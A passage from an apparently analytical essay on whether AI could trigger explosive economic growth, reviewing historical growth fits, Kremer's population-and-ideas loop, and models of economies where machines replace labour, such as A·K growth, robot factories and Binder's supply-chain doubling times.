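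Income figures are worse. Roodman assumes $400 a person in 10,000 BC and fills the gaps before 1500 by supposing that income rose in step with population. He rejects De Long's method for early incomes because it extrapolates from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence. The method also failed to match figures that the economic historian Angus Maddison later published. It has income per person rising from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, while Maddison's figures show a fall from $467 to $453. Roodman also drops the bonus for new goods, because goods improved before 1800 too and he can't say by how much.

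He also found an apparent arithmetic error in the source for one of Hanson's two early population figures, half a million people in the distant past. The source multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million. The corrected figure isn't plausible either, since it would put more people on Earth then than at the dawn of farming.

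When Roodman scaled all his early figures down and then up by their margins of uncertainty, his median forecast for the explosion moved only between 2050 and 2043. But because this test shifts every early figure in the same direction, it can't show what happens if one figure is badly wrong and those around it are not. Garfinkel's critique depends on errors of that kind.

Garfinkel asked whether growth was already speeding up before industrialization. He fitted the equation to population alone, starting in 10,000 BC and adding later data points one at a time. B was not clearly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its plausible range was −0.2 to 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was positive, but mostly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

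He also showed why a good fit to the full series is weak evidence of hyperbolic growth. Suppose population didn't grow at all before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year. That history has a single step in the growth rate and no hyperbola, yet fitting the equation to it gives a B well above zero. The industrial revolution could have been a similar one-time change in how economies grow, and the data would look much as they do.

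Garfinkel looked to archaeology for independent evidence. Researchers estimate past populations by counting remains, such as charcoal and bones, that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period. Many of the resulting graphs show a burst of growth around the start of intensive farming, followed by a plateau or decline. That looks more like steps than a smooth acceleration, though he gives about a one-in-three chance that these data can't distinguish the two. He also sees evidence for steps in the fact that the industrial revolution began in Britain, at a time when China had about thirty times as many people.

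### The replies

In the discussion that followed, Roodman's main objection was that much of Garfinkel's critique tests whether B equals 1, which would make the economy's growth rate proportional to its size. A singularity needs only a B above zero, and Garfinkel accepted this point. His range for B of −0.2 to 0.5 comes close to Roodman's 0.55, so the early data can't firmly exclude either man's view.

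Roodman also objected that you can't say one curve fits better than another until you say what the errors should look like, because any curve fits if the errors can take any form. Garfinkel conceded that point too. Roodman granted that growth may have come in bursts, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of the bursts are in the past.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He gave an example of how much the apparent acceleration in growth depends on the estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the AD 1 estimate is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise over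 the earlier 10,000 years. The usual estimates put that rise at fiftyfold, from about 4 million people to around 200 million, which is close enough to leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration. He argued that discarding the bad data also discards some of the best evidence against that view. He added that the three-era view comes from the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts, uses more adjustable parameters, and fits the better data after 1500 poorly, because growth kept rising for centuries. Garfinkel replied that a transition could easily take a few centuries and should not be expected to follow a neat curve, especially after American crops such as maize and potatoes gave the Old World's population an unusual boost.

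The two also count time differently. Christiano expects growth to speed up once every few doublings of output, however long those take. By that measure, thousands of years of slow growth in the farming era contained only a few chances for growth to speed up, so the lack of acceleration then means little. But world output has doubled about two and a half times since 1975 without growth speeding up, which by the same measure is substantial evidence against the trend. Christiano acknowledged that decades of slowdown should raise the odds of stagnation.

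Christiano and Garfinkel disagree less about the future than about the past. Based on history, Christiano's answer to whether growth will accelerate again is "maybe, maybe not". Garfinkel, who favours explaining industrial growth as a single jump, counts two jumps over human history, including farming, and thinks this alone should give better-than-even odds of at least one more. Unlike a hyperbolic fit, his reading doesn't predict when the next acceleration would come.

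### Growth by equal steps

The newest challenge comes from the opposite direction. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that technology doesn't even grow exponentially. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the earlier sections.) They compare two rules for TFP, output per combined unit of labour and capital:

exponential: next year's TFP = this year's × (1 + g) + noise

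additive: next year's TFP = this year's + b + noise.

If American TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth a year at first, 1.25% after forty years, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after sixty. Under the additive rule, the slowdown in productivity growth that has long puzzled economists is expected, because a constant increment is a shrinking percentage of a growing base.

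The paper tested both rules by estimating the trend at each date from the data available up to then and predicting TFP ten years ahead. The test started with 90% confidence in the exponential rule. With American data from 1890 onward, that confidence barely changed until the 1970s, then shifted almost entirely to the additive rule. The exponential rule's typical error was about 50% larger than the additive rule's. The additive rule also forecast better in all but one of 23 countries, and even in Taiwan during its years of "miracle" growth. The results for China were inconclusive.

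This is strong evidence against exponential TFP growth since the Second World War, but weaker evidence about the long run. The paper doesn't test a hyperbola, and it says the data can't rule out gentler kinds of acceleration. In the American data, the annual increment rose about three and a half times between the 1930s and 1950, which neither rule could have predicted. Philippon's earlier work puts similar breaks around 1650 and 1830. So the frontier seems to advance in straight lines that occasionally become steeper, which is closer to Garfinkel's steps than to a smooth curve. Those breaks may also explain why average growth over a long period can look like a steady percentage.

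In the hyperbolic equation, the additive rule is the case B = −1. Each doubling of TFP takes twice as long as the last. The first, starting in 1947, takes 40 years, the second 80 and the third 160. Output per hour grows faster than TFP because higher productivity also makes it worthwhile to build more capital. With capital's exponent α at one third, output per hour grows one and a half times as fast as TFP, or by about 1.3% a year now. Its next doubling would still take about 70 years, twice as long as at the familiar 2% a year.

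What if AI caused another break as large as the one in the 1930s? Output per hour would then double in about 20 years. That would be a historic boom, but nowhere near explosive growth. For output per hour to grow by 30% a year, the annual increment would have to rise more than twentyfold. (The calculation assumes that AI works through TFP, as past technologies did, and does not itself take the place of workers.)

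### What would tell them apart

The first row below starts the hyperbola from the actual recent growth rate of about 3.5% a year, and the curve then reaches infinity around 2078. Roodman's date of 2047 would require much faster growth than the world has now.

| Reading | Doubling times from here | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola with B = 0.55 | World output: 17 years, then 11, 8 and 5 | Two more decades at 3–4% a year |
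| Sequence of modes | World output: about 20 years, then suddenly a few months | An acceleration spread over decades |
| Single industrial break | World output: about 20 years, until something else changes | Growth that keeps rising as output rises |
| Additive TFP | Output per hour at the frontier: about 70 years, then longer | TFP growth that holds steady or rises for decades |

Growth rates will show which fit is right sooner than levels will, as they did for population. If world growth follows the hyperbola in the first row, it should reach about 4.4% a year by 2036 and 5% by the early 2040s. Annual growth has ranged from −3.2% to 5.9% since 2019, so only averages over many years could show the difference. The additive rule is even harder to check quickly. Under it, American TFP growth would fall from about 0.84% to 0.78% over the next decade, which is too small a change to distinguish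 statistically from a constant rate.

A sudden acceleration would be easier to interpret. On a hyperbola with B at 0.55, output would have to grow about ninefold for growth to rise from 4% to 14% a year, which would take more than thirty years. If growth rose that much in three or four years, the smooth curve would be wrong even though it correctly predicted faster growth, and the case for a new mode, or at least a new break, would be much stronger.

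## Why growth sped up before, and whether AI resembles the cause

Growth data can show an acceleration only after it has begun. To judge beforehand whether AI would cause one, we need to know why growth sped up in the past and whether AI would bring that cause back. The best-known explanation is a loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people.

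### People, ideas and food

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this loop into equations. He assumed, following Malthus, that whenever technology improves, population grows until income per person is back where it started. He also assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. Everyone can then use each invention, because one farmer's use of a new plough design doesn't stop another from using it. In symbols,

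output = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

growth rate of A = g · p,

where A is technology, p is population, T is the fixed amount of land, and g is each person's research productivity. If α is two thirds, doubling A lets the same land support eight times as many people at the same income. Population then grows three times as fast as technology, and in general

growth rate of population = g · p / (1 − α).

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, which von Foerster and his coauthors had fitted to population without an economic theory. In Kremer's model, population growth still rises with population if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of raising it by a fixed percentage. The growth is then roughly proportional to the two-thirds power of population.

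Kremer tested the theory on world population since one million BC, but he relied on the kind of early estimates that Garfinkel distrusts. His other test partly avoids this problem. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges between several regions, and for most of the next 11,500 years the people in each had to rely on their own inventions. Larger regions started with more people, so under the theory they should have ended up with better technology and denser populations.

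| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Kremer's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | – |

Technology in 1500 followed the predicted order, with larger regions more advanced. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and stone tools with handles. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area had nothing to do with technology, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

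That calculation rules out little besides chance, because something else that comes with a large landmass could produce the same order. Davidson notes, for example, that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. Tasmania is harder to explain this way because its people once made bone tools and then lost the skill, which suggests that a few thousand people may be too few even to preserve what their ancestors knew. The formula also fits the Americas poorly, predicting less than a sixth of the actual density.

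Garfinkel objects to Kremer's theory on the grounds that industry began in Britain and not in far more populous China. This objection is weaker than it looks, because ideas spread, however slowly, between countries in contact with each other. The theory therefore applies to their combined population and doesn't predict which country will lead. Kremer also allows research productivity to vary with income and institutions. But something other than population must then explain why the breakthrough came in Britain, and perhaps why it came when it did.

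### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Technology could improve ever faster as population grew, but people can have children only so fast. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth eventually falls behind technological progress, so income per person starts to rise. Once families are rich enough, further gains in income lead them to have fewer children.

Births in England fell from 154 a year per thousand women of childbearing age in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century, according to *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997). World population growth peaked much later, at about 2% a year in the 1960s. In Kremer's historical data, population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. If that pattern had held, today's population of eight billion would be growing by more than 4% a year, but the actual rate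 is below 1%.

Davidson dates the break in the richest countries to about 1880. After that, extra output made people there richer but no longer increased their number. The number of researchers kept growing because population was still rising and a larger share of people went into research, but faster output growth no longer sped up that increase. Charles Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, infers that long-run growth in living standards depends on how fast the number of people looking for ideas grows. Davidson expects that without AI, economic growth will slow this century as population growth does.

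Davidson examined several growth models, which suggest that growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell, rather than for another reason such as ideas becoming harder to find. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still responded to output, even with research as difficult as it actually became. Falling birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if research had stayed much easier. He puts about 75% probability on population growth being the ultimate explanation for the steady growth since then. However, this evidence comes from models that share many assumptions.

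### Other explanations of the industrial revolution

Davidson acknowledges that most research on very long-run growth treats the industrial revolution as a change in the structure of the economy rather than part of a smooth acceleration.

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, imagine an economy with two ways to make the same good. Farms use land, labour and capital, while factories need only labour and capital. Technology improves steadily in both, for reasons outside the model. At first factories are too unproductive to run, so everyone farms, and better technology leads only to more people on the same land. Once factory technology is good enough, workers and capital move into factories, and the fixed supply of land no longer holds income down. They prove that this switch must eventually happen if technology keeps improving.

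The English data fit this story well. Real wages in 1264 were about the same as their average for 1750–1800, but output per hour then rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989. Land also lost most of its economic importance. American farmland was worth 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 and 9% in 1990. However, the model includes no feedback between population and ideas. It explains why living standards began to rise, but not why technology improved so much faster than before.

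Davidson suggests that a fixed supply of land may have limited growth until industry removed that limit, and that the supply of workers may limit growth today. If so, AI could remove this limit too. That would be a reason to expect growth to speed up again, but not by any particular amount, because the new rate would depend on whatever became scarce next.

Galor and Weil keep Kremer's link from population to ideas but add education. When technology changes slowly, children can learn what they need by watching their parents. Fast change makes that knowledge less useful and schooling more valuable, so parents choose to have fewer children and educate them better. As adults, these children improve technology faster, which raises the value of schooling again. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900.

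At first, rising incomes also let families afford more children, and that effect was stronger. Population growth accounted for about two-thirds of output growth in Western Europe between 1500 and 1820, but only a fifth between 1929 and 1990.

In this account, the loop changed form after birth rates fell, with extra output going into education instead of population growth. That can't continue indefinitely, because nobody can spend more than a lifetime in school. AI would change the trade-off between the number of workers and the training each one gets, because a company can copy a trained AI model along with everything it has learned, whereas parents have to educate each child separately.

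### The argument that AI restores the loop

Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could make labour accumulable again, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, developed the argument further. It has five premises:

1. Growth accelerated in the past because extra output produced more workers, as well as more machines and ideas.
2. It stopped accelerating because extra output stopped producing more workers.
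3. AI, together with robots, will be able to do nearly everything workers do, including research and putting new technology into use.
4. People will be able to turn output into more AI workers quickly and cheaply.
5. Nothing else will become scarce enough to keep growth below about 30% a year.

If AI workers could fully replace people, an economy could double its output by doubling its factories and workforce, even with its existing designs. If it also improved the designs, output would more than double. The extra output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more ideas and more output, just as additional people did before 1880.

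The argument also has support that doesn't depend on this history. Davidson takes models built to explain the steady growth of the past century and changes them so that capital can replace labour. With plausible numbers, most of them then produce explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu find the argument persuasive even if the loop is a poor account of the past. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, the economist Matt Clancy, who took the sceptical side in a debate with Besiroglu, agrees that fairly mainstream growth models imply the argument's conclusion. So someone who prefers Hansen and Prescott's explanation of the industrial revolution still has to address the premises about AI. Economists who think institutions matter more than the size of the workforce have a stronger objection, because they would doubt that adding workers of any kind is enough.

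Erdil and Besiroglu tried to quantify the fourth premise. They assumed no technological progress, so growth came only from building more AI workers and other capital. They took an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and calculated that hardware with that much computing power cost about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that saved 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year.

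The result is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. In their equations, growth is proportional to the saving rate and to that cost raised to the power −0.7, so if the hardware to replace one worker cost $150,000, growth would be about 6%. They also assume that capital loses far less than 30% of its value each year. If AI hardware lost 20% a year and other capital lost 5%, the original growth rate of 30% would drop to about 15%. Nobody knows yet what an AI worker would cost, because no AI system does everything a typical worker does.

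They add that growth could pass 30% for a while even without a lasting loop. If AI automated a large share of work within a few years, output would rise to a much higher level in that time, and growth would be explosive until it got there. This is the one-time rise in output described earlier, but larger and faster.

The fifth premise is the hardest to assess. Possible limits include regulation, raw materials, energy and the time experiments take. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that a limit of this kind would prevent 30% growth, but he wrote that he had spent very little time on the question.

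### The odds they gave

In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplied a probability of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a probability of over one third that it would then cause explosive growth. The estimates of AI progress available to him varied widely. His own earlier method, based on historical analogies, put the chance of human-level AI by 2080 at 15%, while a colleague's put it at about 70%.

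Economists were far more confident that growth would stay slow. In a survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey included growth data only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even", but they warn against confidence in that number. If the odds of both happening are even, each step must be at least that likely. For example, if they thought widespread automation was 80% likely, they would have to put the chance of explosive growth after automation at more than 60%.

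By 2025 they had become convinced that explosive growth would come, but not until 2045 or later, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, which interviewed them that year. They had also founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so they now had a financial interest in the idea. Researchers who share their general outlook disagree about dates. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil and a colleague differ by factors of two or three on when AI will reach major milestones.

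### The record of electricity and computers

*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, by Charles Jones, argues that AI may instead resemble the inventions of the past 150 years, which changed how people lived but left American income per person on its 2% growth trend. Thomas Edison was beginning to experiment with electric light in the 1870s, and fifty years later electricity had transformed factories and cities. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Jones writes that some later inventions also automated part of the search for new ideas by giving scientists better instruments.

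The inventions may still have contributed substantially. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the Council of Economic Advisers, cites a 2010 estimate that information technology raised American GDP by about 14%. Spread over 25 years, that would be about half a percentage point of growth a year. Without computers, annual growth might have been nearer 1.5%, and AI could similarly do no more than offset the drag from slower population growth.

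Jones thinks AI could break this pattern. He calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, although he expects weak links to delay the largest gains. In his 2025 talk, he said that studying the 2% trend for his whole career had biased him towards pessimism, but that he was persuaded AI could be different over the next 25 years. He described another stretch of 2% growth as the worst case. In his February 2026 slides, he predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

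The main reply to the comparison with electricity and computers is that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to make the judgements. Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, but still needs someone to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Davidson accepts that decades of automation have not raised the growth rate, but says that in models of automation, replacing all human work has much more radical effects than replacing part of it.

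The steady 2% trend is therefore weaker evidence against the loop than it first appears. It began at about the time birth rates fell, and the theory predicts steady growth whenever machines can multiply but workers can't. The trend does show that an economy can automate an enormous amount of work, including some research, without growing any faster. Anyone who expects AI to raise growth above the trend has to explain why it would automate nearly all the remaining work.

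### Which comparison fits AI in late 2026

| | People before 1880 | Computers, 1970–2020 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can output produce more of them? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to add one more | Around 15 years to raise a child | Months | Minutes to copy a model, but months or years to build chips and power plants |
| Work they can do | All of it | Tasks that people specify in detail | Much of the work done on computers, little physical work |
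| Who mostly chooses what to research? | People | People | People |

We can't tell from heavy spending on AI which comparison is right. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that AI-related investment added 1.3 percentage points to annualized American growth in the first half of 2025. This shows that people can turn output into more AI, as the loop requires. But they could also turn output into more computers and more railways, on which spending peaked at 2.6% of American GDP in 1854. Heavy investment in a machine restarts the loop only if the machine can replace the workers who limit growth.

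The range of work AI can do is better evidence, and in this respect AI has become less like the older technologies. In late 2024 Jones gave an AI model an economics problem that had taken him a couple of hours, and it found the answer in five minutes, though he later found that it had also made mistakes. In September 2025 he thought AI might automate most coding within a decade. As of late 2026, AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Computers could do comparable work before only when people told them exactly how, and electricity never could.

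In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers classed current AI as "specialized", along with calculators, because it could not perform every task a person can. It still cannot, but the category is too broad to be very useful, since it groups calculators, which do one kind of task, with systems that do a large share of what programmers and mathematicians do. The Council accepts that AI able to do all human tasks would raise growth to 45% a year, citing a 2001 paper by Hanson, but leaves that case out of its analysis.

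The loop from output to more AI still depends on human workers. People build the data centres and power plants, operate the chip factories, and decide which research results to act on. Companies can add AI models much faster than they can add workers to do these jobs. In research and software, AI has begun to resemble the additional people in Kremer's loop, but in the economy as a whole it still looks more like electricity, a powerful tool that makes a limited number of workers more productive.

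If AI and robots took over the remaining jobs, past growth rates would be a poor guide to the new one. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that in the standard theory, long-run growth can't be much faster than population growth, which has a biological ceiling of around 3% a year. AI workers wouldn't have that ceiling, so their number could grow as fast as factories could make chips, robots and power equipment. Hanson's ratios between growth modes and Roodman's curve don't measure how fast that is.

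## Growth when machines replace labour in production

If machines did all production work, growth would depend on how quickly they could produce more machines. To isolate that effect, suppose technology stops improving once machines do every job. The economy could then grow only by building more of what it already makes.

### From diminishing returns to A·K

Each year an economy saves a share s of its output and invests it in new capital, while a share δ of its existing capital wears out. Capital therefore grows at the rate

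s · (Y/K) − δ,

where Y/K is output per unit of capital. Take an economy that saves 30% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and produces one unit of output for every three units of capital. Its capital grows by 0.3 × ⅓ − 0.05, or 5% a year.

If people do the work and their number is fixed, this growth soon fades. With capital's exponent α at one third, doubling capital cuts output per unit of capital from 0.33 to 0.21 and capital growth from 5% to 1.3%. Growth ends when output per unit of capital has halved, because all saving then goes into replacing worn-out machines. By then capital is 2.8 times its original size, but output is only 1.4 times its original size.

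Now suppose machines can do the workers' jobs. Businesses can spend part of each investment on equipment and the rest on machine workers, so the two grow together. Output per unit of capital then no longer falls, and the production function becomes

Y = A · K.

Here A is output per unit of capital, not total factor productivity. The Foundation for American Innovation gets the same equation by setting the exponent on capital in the ordinary production function to 1. Growth is now s·A − δ as long as s, A and δ stay the same. The economy in the example keeps growing by 5% a year, doubling about every 14 years, which is roughly the pace of Hanson's industrial mode.

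So replacing labour lets growth continue without new technology, but doesn't necessarily make it fast. If the same economy saved 18% of its output, it would grow by only 1% a year. The table shows what it would take for output to double faster, with δ at 5% throughout.

| Saving rate s | Output per unit of capital A | Growth rate s·A − δ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33 | 5% | 14 years |
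| 57% | 0.33 | 14% | 5 years |
| 30% | 0.63 | 14% | 5 years |
| 100% | 0.33 | 28% | 2.4 years |
| 60% | 1.24 | 69% | 1 year |
| 30% | 2.5 | 69% | 1 year |

(These are continuous growth rates, since machines can reinvest their output as they go. The doubling time is then simply ln 2 divided by the rate.)

At the original value of A, the economy can't double every year even if it saves all its output. Cheaper machine workers would raise A because the same investment would buy more of them. In Trammell and Korinek's model (*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, 2023), A is proportional to the cost of a machine worker raised to the power −(1 − α). If α is one third, halving that cost raises A by 59%. To double every year while saving 30%, the example economy would need machine workers to cost about one-twentieth as much.

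### When the result holds

Trammell and Korinek reviewed the main models of an automated economy and concluded that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, even if people still did all the research. This holds only if machines substitute well enough for workers (an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1), people save more than a negligible share of output, and machines can reproduce themselves quickly enough. In the latest American data in the review, which run to 2025, the elasticity was still no higher than 1.

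The elasticity could rise without any breakthrough in machines. If a machine that does all human work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. Trammell and Korinek infer that rapid growth will probably come at some point, whether or not current data show signs of it. Wages have to keep rising until then, which normally requires better technology. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models another route, in which firms automate more tasks as they accumulate data and capital. The economy can then end up close to A·K even if capital and labour are complements at any given level of automation.

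A shift of income from wages to capital might raise the saving rate, because people who live on income from capital save more than people who live on wages. But the rate might fall if retired people own most of the machines and want to spend the income from them.

Growth can speed up even if machines don't replace people everywhere. Suppose machines can build more machines unaided, but people still help make consumer goods. If σ is 1 in consumer goods, consumption grows at α times the rate of capital. With α at one third, machines that doubled every year would double consumption every three years. If σ is below 1, the amount of human work eventually limits consumption, however many machines there are.

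The usual objection to growth of this kind is that the supply of land and minerals is fixed. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources earn less than 5% of income. If land has an exponent of 0.05 and capital one of 0.95, growth eventually stops if technology doesn't improve. But in the example economy, capital would grow 300-fold before its growth rate halved, and about a million-fold before it stopped growing. This assumes that other inputs can substitute fairly well for land and energy. Short-run estimates for energy suggest they can't, though substitution gets easier over longer periods.

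### Hanson's machine workers

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998), Hanson applied the same growth equation to the whole world economy, assuming that 5% of capital wears out each year. Counting human skills and improvements in technology as capital, he estimated that in 1995 capital returned 15% a year and people reinvested 56% of output, which gives growth of 3.4% a year. He argued that much faster growth would require a technology that raised the return on even the worst project people still invest in, so it would have to improve almost every kind of capital.

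Machine workers might start an era of much faster growth, because almost every project uses labour. Hanson (1998) announced a model of such workers in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The Council of Economic Advisers cites the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, for growth of 45% a year.

In the model, output depends on labour, ordinary capital and computers, with exponents of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. General technology improves by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. While people do the work, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once computers can do people's jobs at a competitive price, labour's exponent is added to theirs:

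growth = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45.

Output then doubles every 18 months, or every 27 months if some jobs remain exclusively human.

Nearly all of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. The formula gives growth of 4.3% if prices stay constant, no faster than with human workers, and 25% if they halve every four years. The acceleration depends on falling prices because Hanson chose exponents that add up to less than 1, so extra capital still has diminishing returns after machines replace people. He chose low exponents to keep the estimate conservative, and raising them by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. But he also assumed that capital never wears out and that producers can build it instantly, which raises the estimate.

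Hanson gave three reasons for faster growth in the 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum:

1. People could build capable machines much faster than they can raise and educate children. He thought this could easily double or quadruple the growth rate.
2. Computing costs have long fallen faster than the economy has grown. If computers made up most of the workforce, the cost of workers would fall at that pace too.
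3. A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster still.

Only the first applies if technology stands still. It would cut a 15-year doubling time to between four and eight years, which is still much longer than the week to a month that the article forecasts from history.

Hanson's blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* estimates that machine workers alone could produce much faster growth. It argues that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months and lack only the workers to use it. If machines did that work, an A·K economy might double every month or so. This is plausible only if factories can reproduce everything they need that quickly.

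### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough research note, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI would direct human workers. It would watch manual workers through phones or other sensors and advise them, and it would also run their companies better. Forethought estimates that better work would double physical output, better management would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. It rounds the combined effect to a tenfold increase. This rise would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

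The estimate for management looks high. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He assumes AI could close only about a third of such gaps. The rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error.

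Robot factories come next, and Forethought estimates their doubling time in two ways. One starts from American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it uses. This calculation leaves out labour costs, but running factories around the clock might roughly make up for that. AI management might also speed up production two- to fourfold, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

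The other calculation estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to one or two years because robot makers would have to build new factories and pay extra to build them quickly, then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers. The main text gives a final figure of about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

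Both calculations assume that owners reinvest everything their robots earn. Manufacturing's figures imply an A of 0.48, which would double output in about seven years at a saving rate of 30%. On the other hand, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that such high returns would attract outside money, so at first the number of robots could grow as fast as factories could build them. The stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at times of high demand.

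In Forethought's last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build almost anything. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought treats days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. The flies and rats show that chemistry allows something with a brain to reproduce rapidly, but they don't make steel or computer chips, and nobody knows how to build a machine that can both reproduce that fast and make such things.

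### The whole supply chain

A robot factory also needs mines, power stations and suppliers. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder used US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He added data on how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out. For any growth rate, these figures show how much steel, machinery and electricity the industries would need to maintain current production, replace worn-out equipment and expand. The economy's maximum growth rate is the highest rate at which the industries can supply one another with all of this. The mathematician John von Neumann devised this way of calculating it.

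The table gives doubling times in years. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition added | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free machine labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers at estimated cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays of six months for buildings, one for equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
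| People consume part of output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

This economy grows much faster than the A·K example because it reinvests more and produces a different mix of goods. Machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is now, and no investment goes into houses or shops.

The price of robots matters less in Binder's calculation than in Trammell and Korinek's formula. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000, and even making labour free would shorten the doubling time only from 1.2 to 1.1 years. Firms in the formula can replace machinery with ever more robots as robots get cheaper. Binder instead keeps each industry's present mix of inputs, so the need for machinery limits growth when robots are cheap. But if robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise to 2.1 years.

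Binder's tables may also explain Hanson's estimate of a few weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates in its fourth part that the machine-tool industry could, in about a month, produce enough machine tools to replace those used in its own supply chain. The whole economy takes much longer because all industries have to expand together.

Saving is the biggest uncertainty in the table. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a doubling time of 20 months if people reinvest half of output, and argues that competition would push countries to reinvest most of it. American private investment is now about 18% of GDP. One reader of the series asked who would want all those goods, giving the example of "buying a car every other day". Another replied that demand for weapons or huge construction projects has no obvious limit. That is possible, but an arms race rather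 than ordinary demand would then be driving growth.

Binder also measures physical output and does not convert it to GDP, because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse. Gross world product would therefore not necessarily double each year even if the output of steel, machinery and electricity did.

Today's economy would need time to reach these speeds, since it makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition, using energy supply as a proxy for the size of the economy. With half of output saved, plants running day and night, and half-year construction delays, energy supply doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. In a simpler version of the model, the size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. Devoting 13% of GDP to automated industry doubles total output in about five years, while devoting 0.1% doubles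 it in about twelve.

Producers could also change their methods. In his third part, Binder lets them drop offices and driver's cabs, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older techniques that used more workers and less machinery. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill might be a better model than a modern one. He estimates that the economy could then double every four to eight months, though he is unsure how far firms could cut equipment costs.

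### Time, energy, materials and land

Construction time becomes more important as growth speeds up. If new capital starts working only after a delay of τ years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a · e^(−gτ),

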